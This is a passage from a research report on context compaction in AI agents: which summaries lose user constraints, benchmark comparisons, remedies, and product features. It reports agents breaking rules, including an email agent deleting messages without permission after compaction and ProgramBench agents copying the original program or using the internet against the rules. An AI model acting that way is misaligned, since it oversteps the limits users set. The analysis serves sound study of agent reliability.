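| Agent summarizes its own history | 0.59 | 0.38 | Baseline |
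| Remove old tool outputs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Save the full history to a file as well | Little change | About 0.24 | Little change |
| Remove older reasoning before summarizing | 0.43 | Little change | Little change |
| Have Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 | Little change |

No method clearly outperformed ordinary summaries on any benchmark. This is most surprising for saved histories, because the agent could in principle recover everything from them. But as with any external notes, the agent still has to look for what it lost, and on these tasks it could get much of that from its own code instead.

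Of the three models, apparently only GPT-5.4 relied on information in its reasoning that didn't appear elsewhere in the history, which shows why a method should be tested on more than one model. Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries worked for Opus but not for the GPT models, which may be because Haiku is a smaller model from the same company as Opus.

These comparisons are too small to rule out moderate effects. They cover three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs per task and configuration. Each PaperBench score therefore comes from about six runs. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. The scores exclude runs that produced no valid submission. These failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no method consistently caused more of them.

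### Rules that exist only in the context

Files preserve what the agent has built, but they usually don't record how the user wanted the work done. ProgramBench tests this because its first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and must write its own implementation. OpenCode's summary replaces that message, so a rule remains in the context only if the summary repeats it.

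On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, although the summary instructions asked the model to keep constraints that should persist. The number of rules left out varied greatly between models.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
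| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Losses can build up because each later summary starts from an earlier one, and nothing else in the context restores a missing rule. But the GPT models also compacted more often than Claude, so they probably account for most of the later summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may reflect this change in the mix of models.

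Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary contained the rules. A researcher independently labeled 110 of the summaries and got very similar results. When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the reported losses may be slightly too low.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* attributes the pattern to what the agent needs to keep working. An agent would soon stop if its summary left out the current goal or the file names, but it can continue without the ban on internet access, and the benchmark score may not show that anything is wrong.

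The researchers found a similar pattern in SWE-chat, a collection of real programming sessions between people and agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and had Claude Sonnet 5 extract 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. A second, stricter model put the total loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, with the same broad difference between types.

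### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower survival rate. The paper studies side constraints, which are instructions about how to work or what not to do, rather than what to produce. For example, a user might ask an agent to write an email but show the draft before sending it. In the main tests, summaries and other shortened contexts preserved 17% of these constraints on average.

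The tests used histories of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool-using agents and web research. The researchers normally added one constraint to the user's first message, compacted the history once, and used GPT-5.4 to check whether the constraint was still there. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were open, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two other methods didn't write summaries. One kept the last five turns, and the other deleted words that a small model rated as unimportant. Both lost almost every constraint placed at the start.

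The SWE-chat figure of 81% covers a different mix of instructions. More than a third of its constraints describe features to build, which Wang and colleagues would count as part of the task. Instructions about how to work and limits on what to change are closer to side constraints, and about 64% of those survived. The difference in definitions therefore explains some of the gap, but a large gap remains.

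Long, disconnected histories account for more of the loss. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics. An instruction at the start applied to everything that followed, but a model could easily mistake it for part of an old conversation. Summaries of these chats kept constraints least often. GPT-5.4-mini's retention rate ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of history and the summarizing instructions.

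Joined histories can't explain the whole gap either. The researchers also took 126 constraints from real bug reports, along with the complete agent runs that followed, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Several features of an instruction also mattered:

- **Distance.** Summaries usually kept a constraint more often when the user had stated it near the end, close to the request for a summary. SWE-chat users could add instructions at any point, so some of theirs were probably recent.
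- **Length of the history.** With 10,000 tokens of tool use, survival reached about 90%. It fell as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens, even though the summaries stayed about the same length.
- **Wording.** In one set of summaries by gpt-oss-120b, marking a constraint as important raised survival from 24.4% to 38.3%. Adding that it applied to the whole session did not raise it further.
- **Type.** Constraints on the process of reaching an answer survived least often. Preferences between equally good answers tended to survive best, but even their highest average was 36%.
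- **Repetition.** Restating a constraint helped, although the benefit leveled off at about 30 repetitions.

The choice of model may matter as much as any of these. The table compares the results, with the ProgramBench figures converted from rules lost to rules kept.

| Instructions tested | Model that wrote the summary | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Side constraints added to long histories | Mostly open models, with two simpler methods | 17% on average |
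| Constraints in real fault reports | Several models and simpler methods | At most 28.6% |
| ProgramBench rules | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
| ProgramBench rules | GPT-5.4 | 41% |
| ProgramBench rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| SWE-chat, how to work and what to leave alone | Models used in Claude Code | About 64% |
| SWE-chat, all constraints | Models used in Claude Code | 81% |

On ProgramBench, the three models received the same rules in the same harness, yet the rates at which those rules survived compaction cover almost the whole range from 17% to 81%. The comparison isn't perfectly even because GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 compacted more often. Still, neither figure is a general survival rate for user instructions, so a developer would have to measure the rate for a particular model, harness and kind of session.

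### Summarizing a summary

Most of these survival rates cover a single compaction. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tracked the same constraints through three compactions. They placed 20 project decisions, such as a ban on a popular database and a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in a simulated 88-turn conversation. A model summarized the conversation, and after more work, it summarized that summary together with the new material.

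| Compactions | Total compression | Constraints still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 1 | 9 times | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% |

The second round kept only about two thirds of the constraints left by the first, and the third kept about three quarters of the rest. If every round had kept 91% of the remaining constraints, 75% would have survived all three. The larger losses fit the earlier calculation, in which new material displaces old facts when the summary can't grow with the history. At the third round's rate, only about one of the 20 constraints would remain after ten rounds, although those that survive the early rounds may be more likely than average to be kept.

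The conversation was about 23,000 characters long, or roughly 6,000 tokens, so no current model would need to compact it. The test is an artificial case of strong compression, and Zahn and Chana were proposing a rival storage method. Still, the test shows that a high survival rate after one compaction can be a poor predictor of survival after the next two.

They also tested ordinary facts by having a model condense 2,000 drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then answer 20 questions about them. It got 40% right and said it didn't have the information for the rest. The 40% is unlikely to hold for all 2,000 facts, because the summary would have had to store 800 of them in fewer than four characters each.

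Because the model admits when it is missing a fact, asking it directly can reveal that a measurement was lost. But nobody asks an agent whether it remembers every instruction before it acts, so a missing rule may go unnoticed until the agent breaks it.

### Whether agents break the rules they lose

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without permission. Once its context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not give it permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

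The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. The sessions aren't independent, because they combine 20 random starting points with five versions of the message, but the difference is large.

When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. One summary wrongly described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when it was to suggest deletions. A repeated instruction then conflicts with the summary's description of the task.

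*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found a much weaker connection on ProgramBench between a rule's absence from the summary and the agent breaking it. The paper checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next, using only runs where the agent had not cheated before the first compaction. The agent broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule the summary had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In SWE-chat, agents violated 29% of the missing constraints that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones, but this difference is also uncertain.

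The type of task could explain the contrast. The email agent's obvious next step was the action the user had forbidden. A programming agent can write and test code for hours without a reason to copy the original program, so losing the rule often has no immediate effect.

The timing of the cheating also differs between models. Claude Opus 4.6 first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, but the two GPT models did so in only 1 of 21. In 15 of the other 20 GPT runs, the first violation followed a summary that had lost the relevant rule. This doesn't prove that the loss caused the violation, because these models' summaries omitted most rules anyway. According to the study's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out lost rules as its cause, but the study's breakdown supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6.

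Ordinary scores may not reflect these violations. The researchers rescored ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed roughly level as compactions increased, but the new scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. Runs with more compactions also tend to be longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule, so compaction may not cause the whole decline.

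### Remedies for lost instructions and unfinished work

Asking for better summaries helps only partly. OpenCode already instructed the models to preserve constraints, but they still dropped many. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at side constraints. More constraints survived, but still fewer than 40% in the long chats.

A harness can protect the initial instructions by copying the user's first message into every new context, as CompAct-Bench does with the task. This would have preserved all three ProgramBench rules while adding little text to each context. It would not preserve instructions that the user adds later.

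Wang and colleagues therefore keep side constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any constraint it finds into the list. After compaction, the harness adds the list to the summary. The table compares this approach with summaries alone, averaged over several compaction methods. To measure compliance, the researchers asked a model to choose between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it.

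| Type of history | Constraints kept, summary → list | Compliance, summary → summary and list |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% → 93.7% | 54.4% → 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% → 95.1% | 53.7% → 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% → 90.3% | 53.9% → 93.4% |

With only the summary, compliance was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The list raised it almost to the level reached when the researchers gave the model the constraint directly. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. The method works because it examines each instruction when the user gives it, instead of searching for it later among thousands of lines of tool output. These results come from constraints the researchers added themselves, so real instructions may be harder to recognize. A harness would also need to update the list when a user withdraws or changes an instruction.

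Zahn and Chana store individual facts in a database and look them up by subject and property. Their store lost none of the facts or constraints in the compaction tests. Looking up a measurement is easy because a question about it identifies the entry. Looking up a ban on using a particular database is harder, because the agent has to think to check for a ban before it chooses a database. Keeping such rules in the context avoids that step.

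A list of instructions does little to preserve unfinished reasoning. SelfCompact, the harness from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, may help more because it lets the model wait to summarize until it has settled a sub-problem. In the school example, this could have delayed the summary until the agent had ruled out Emmanuel College. But in a difficult search, the agent may have an unresolved candidate almost all the time, and the context could fill before it reaches a good point to summarize.

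CompAct-Bench offers some indirect support for choosing carefully when to compact. Software tasks succeeded 86.9% of the time if the agent had edited a file before compaction and 53.0% if it hadn't. Among runs stopped after a quarter of their actions, the rates were 89.2% and 53.1%, so later interruptions don't fully explain the gap. Tasks with early edits may have been easier, so the comparison doesn't prove that waiting for an edit would help. Chen and colleagues fixed the timing of compaction in advance and never let the model choose it.

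Choosing when to compact helps less with preserving rules. An instruction in the first message is no easier to preserve after the agent finishes a sub-problem, and waiting adds more text between the instruction and the summary.

*Slipstream* checks a summary against what the agent does next. This can expose a missing fact that the agent needs soon, such as a test result that its next step depends on. The check is less likely to detect a missing rule, because the next few actions may have nothing to do with it. Half of the SWE-chat constraints that summaries dropped never became relevant again in the rest of the session. In the ProgramBench cases above, agents broke a particular missing rule before the next compaction only 0.6% of the time. Even a perfect comparison of the next few actions would usually find nothing wrong, and the rule would still be missing if it became relevant later.

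## What deployed systems show

Most runs in the training experiments crossed fewer than ten boundaries. Companies have since built compaction into products and run much longer chains, but they often change several things at once, so their results are harder to interpret.

### How compaction became a product feature

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November 2025. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls it the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the model compacts its session each time it nears the window's limit, until it finishes the task.

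OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and that in internal evaluations it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. At 100 tokens a second, 24 hours of continuous writing would produce 8.6 million tokens, but a programming agent also spends time waiting for tests to finish. OpenAI gives no success rate for runs of this length.

The launch scores don't isolate the effect of compaction. Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, but the new model also ran at a higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI credits the use of several context windows for better results in computer-security tests, where the logs of many commands quickly fill the context. OpenAI allowed up to ten windows per run in those tests but doesn't report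 scores with compaction turned off.

Three outside groups also tested the model before release, and OpenAI summarizes their results:

- **METR**, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tried a harness with compaction. It did not find that the model performed significantly better than in METR's usual harness.
- **Apollo Research**, which tests models for deception, turned compaction on for every task setup in which at least one earlier run had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings.
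- **Irregular**, a security company, had too little time to experiment much with compaction. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so.

METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR's tests are weak tests of compaction, because METR may not have made full use of it and many of the tasks may have fit into one context window.

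Anthropic added compaction to its API when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It promised "effectively infinite conversations" in the release note, which API Evangelist's *Claude Opus 4.6 and the compaction API* (2026) reproduces. The release also offered a million-token window, but the price of input doubled from $5 to $10 per million tokens once a request exceeded 200,000 tokens, according to InfoQ's *Claude Opus 4.6 Introduces Adaptive Reasoning and Context Compaction for Long-Running Agents*. A request with 190,000 tokens of input therefore cost $0.95, and one with 210,000 cost $2.10, which gave developers a reason to compact long before the window was full.

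Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide to the first version of the feature, gives the default trigger as 150,000 tokens and the minimum as 50,000. The default prompt is to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention instructions about how to work or limits on what the agent may do, which summaries lose most often. Developers can replace this prompt. Once the model has written the summary, the API drops every earlier message, including the user's first unless the developer adds it again.

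Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version that lets the developer's software choose when to request a summary. It can keep the latest turns word for word. It can also prepare the summary while the agent keeps working, which avoids the delay that *Slipstream* measured.

### Token budgets of up to 10 million

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the compaction settings for three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, and DeepSearchQA, whose questions require complete lists of answers that take extensive searching to find. In the multi-agent versions, a coordinating agent had no search tools and assigned all the research to sub-agents.

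| Test | Compaction began at | Total token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, one agent | 50,000 | 10 million | 83.7% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 50,000, for the coordinator | 1 million, for the coordinator | 86.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50,000 | 3 million | 53.0% |
| DeepSearchQA, best run with one agent | 50,000 | 3 or 10 million | 91.3% |
| DeepSearchQA, several agents | 50,000 | 3 million per agent | 92.5% |

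If the limit counts each token once, a run that used all 10 million tokens would cross about 200 boundaries. At a survival rate of 0.98 per boundary, a fact from the first segment would reach the end about 2% of the time. Few runs were that long, because the model answered most questions before reaching the limit.

On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate as Anthropic raised the token limit from 1 million to 10 million, mainly because it got more of the hardest questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved with a larger limit, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. When the two Opus models used the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher. Compaction lets a model use more tokens, but the model has to be good enough to benefit from them.

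These runs involved a lot of searching and probably little long reasoning. Anthropic turned off the model's separate thinking mode for BrowseComp because the model scored higher without it. The model also had information about its token limit, so a higher limit may have led it to search for longer before answering.

### When an empty context beats a summary

A larger token budget gives the model more chances to find the answer, so a higher score doesn't prove that the summaries carried useful progress forward. Developers of two open models compared summaries with a method that carries almost nothing forward.

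More than 20% of DeepSeek-V3.2's search runs exceeded its 128,000-token window. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tests several ways to continue once the context is 80% full, at about 102,000 tokens. "Summary" condenses the history and restarts from the result. "Discard-all" deletes every earlier tool call and restarts with an otherwise fresh context. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) repeats the comparison with another model on 200 BrowseComp questions.

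| Model | No context management | Summary | Discard-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | Up to 60.2%, 364 steps | 67.6% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Not given | 57.0%, 131 steps | 66.0%, 302 steps |

Deleting the history scored 7 to 9 points higher than summarizing it. With only 200 questions, each score for Step 3.5 Flash has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but deletion scored higher with both models.

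*Step 3.5 Flash* suggests that Discard-all works because it lets the model start the question over until it finds an answer it can verify. If a single attempt finds the answer 30% of the time and the model always recognizes a correct answer, three independent attempts succeed 66% of the time. BrowseComp suits this approach because its answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check. Starting over also discards mistaken guesses, which a summary can record as settled, as happened with Emmanuel College.

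Step 3.5 Flash also took more than twice as many steps with Discard-all, which could explain much of that method's advantage. Extra steps are a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-V3.2, because its summarizing runs were already long. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes Summary as relatively inefficient. It also reports that Discard-all took far fewer steps to score about the same as running several searches in parallel and choosing the one with the fewest steps.

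A model that discards everything never builds a chain of reasoning longer than one window. If a proof needed ten windows of dependent steps, Discard-all would keep sending the model back to the start. A high score on BrowseComp can come from many short searches, without a long serial chain. Anthropic didn't compare its summaries with fresh starts, so the gains from its larger budgets could also come partly from many short searches.

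Discard-all is still in use. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, uses it at 95,000 tokens when comparing its largest model with leading commercial ones on BrowseComp. According to the report, the harness differs between models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Playing unfamiliar games with and without old reasoning

Later steps depend more on earlier ones in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The agent receives no rules or goals and has to infer them from the effects of its actions. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so an agent that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it scores lower.

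OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly on the benchmark. After each action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

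OpenAI changed both settings so that its harness kept the reasoning from one action to the next and, when the context reached 175,000 tokens, compacted the history instead of cutting off the oldest part. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The model also wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. With its reasoning retained, it thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from the beginning.

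ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on games it doesn't publish. In its Standard harness, the model selects notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness instead preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize reports the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
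|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the difference ranges from 36 points at max effort to more than 80 at low. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any in the other, where all the scores are close to 100%. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to repeat more of it, so limiting its thinking probably does more harm.

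Retaining the reasoning also reduced token use and running time. Across 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Across all runs, those using the Provider Adapter took a little over a quarter as long as those in the other harness. At max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

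### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Both comparisons changed two settings at once: whether the model's reasoning was retained and whether compaction was used. OpenAI says that retaining the reasoning helped and that adding compaction then helped further, but both OpenAI and ARC Prize report only the combined result. Retaining the reasoning plausibly matters, since in an earlier experiment GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell when the harness removed older reasoning before summarizing.

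The results with no reasoning effort suggest other causes as well. At that setting, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If it had little or none, most of that gain came from another difference between the harnesses, such as how much of the visible history the model could still see. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, or why the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

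The harnesses also differ in how closely they match the model's training. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and with summaries when a conversation grows too long. The model may never have been trained to work the way the Standard harness requires. Training a model to write and use its own notes could therefore close part of the gap, much as a Memento model might perform better without its old internal states if it had been trained without them.

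The result for Astra is stronger evidence than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, because ARC Prize ran the Astra test and used unpublished games. OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 Sol test itself, on 25 public games, and had an interest in showing that the official harness understated its model's ability. But both models come from the same company, so the results may not hold for models with different training.

Neither source reports how often the harness compacted the context during a game. If most games fit into one window, the near-perfect scores come mainly from retaining the reasoning and are weak evidence about whether a model can continue from a summary. The average number of compactions per game would settle this.

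The games also require the agent to remember less than open-ended research does. The agent sees the current state of the game at every turn, and it can rediscover a forgotten rule by trying an action again, though this lowers its score. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A complete list of the rules, the object positions and the current plan would be nearly enough to continue such a game, much as the solver's state is for Sudoku.

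### Claims of perfect scores from agents with stored memory

Two other systems reportedly completed every public game with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA claims a score of 100% for its agent AVO, which completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. AVO stores earlier attempts, test results and accumulated reasoning in a persistent memory outside the context. A supervisor also monitors the agent for repeated unproductive work and can redirect it. The second system, VISTA, completed the same levels in 7,542 actions, according to NVIDIA.

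These are unverified claims by the systems' developers. Anyone can play the public games, so a developer can adjust a harness until it performs well on them. ARC Prize's own score for Claude Opus 5 is about 30%, but NVIDIA cautions that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and test conditions also differ. NVIDIA adds that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the memory.

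NVIDIA also describes a seven-day run in which AVO tried more than 500 approaches to speeding up a program for NVIDIA's graphics chips and saved 40 versions. The run was far longer than the day-long runs OpenAI reported. As in KernelBench, however, the agent could save each improved program and measure its speed again, so it didn't have to keep a record of its progress in its context.

### Who can read the carried state

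In the Standard harness, people can read the notes that Astra carried forward, although the model wrote them in a shorthand of its own. ARC Prize gives several examples:

- "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, the fact that it carries nothing, and the direction it faces.
- "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for three changes, in order, to mechanisms with the color codes 8 and 10.
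- "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" lists the coordinates of the controls that perform three operations.

A reader with the game open can decode most of this and check the coordinates. Even ARC Prize, the evaluator, cannot read the reasoning retained in the Provider Adapter harness. It can see what Astra did in its best runs, but not the plans and conclusions Astra carried from one move to the next.

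Developers who use compaction through OpenAI's API face the same limit. The current guide describes the result as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The new context can also contain readable items from the old one, and the example response in OpenAI's *Compact conversation* begins with an ordinary message. According to the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, earlier documentation was more specific and stated that OpenAI kept all user messages word for word and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item.

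Encryption also hides what kind of information the item contains. The earlier documentation said the item preserved the model's "latent understanding", which could mean internal states of the kind Memento keeps. But OpenAI's current guide also calls the compaction result a summary, so encrypted text seems more likely. xAI, the developer of Grok, returns an encrypted item in the same format, and the example in its *Advanced API Usage* tells developers to pass it on unchanged.

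Anthropic's first version was more open. Its guide describes a block that contains the summary, and developers could write the prompt that produced it. According to Anthropic's newer overview, Claude still writes the summary and developers can still use custom prompts. The overview explains where to put the returned block but not whether developers can read it.

Some of the most useful measurements of compaction require readable summaries. Researchers could count the ProgramBench rules missing from OpenCode's summaries because those summaries were ordinary text. They found that GPT-5.4 kept 41% of the rules, but that result describes compaction in OpenCode and is only weak evidence about OpenAI's own compaction. If OpenAI still keeps every user message, all three rules would survive automatically. But outsiders can't count the facts or failed approaches missing from an encrypted item, so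 they have to infer the losses from what the agent does next.

Evaluators can preserve more of the evidence by choosing a different compaction method. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, develops the evaluation software Inspect. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that Inspect keeps the full history of a run even after the model can no longer see it. By default, automatic compaction begins when the context is 90% full and uses the provider's own method if there is one. An evaluator can instead have a model write a readable summary and compare it with the original history. This method also preserves the standing instructions and the original input, and it can warn the agent to save important information to files before compaction. However, the test may then no longer match the conditions in which people actually use the model.

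Providers are also making it harder for developers to use their own compaction methods. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, when a developer sends the model's thinking back, Anthropic checks whether the developer has changed the earlier conversation. The check applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026, and later models will enforce it for everyone. A harness that writes its own summary but keeps recent turns has to remove the thinking from those turns, whereas Anthropic's compaction can keep it. Anthropic expects developers' own compaction to be the most common reason existing products need changes. Developers can still replace the whole history with their own summary, but the model then loses all its earlier thinking.
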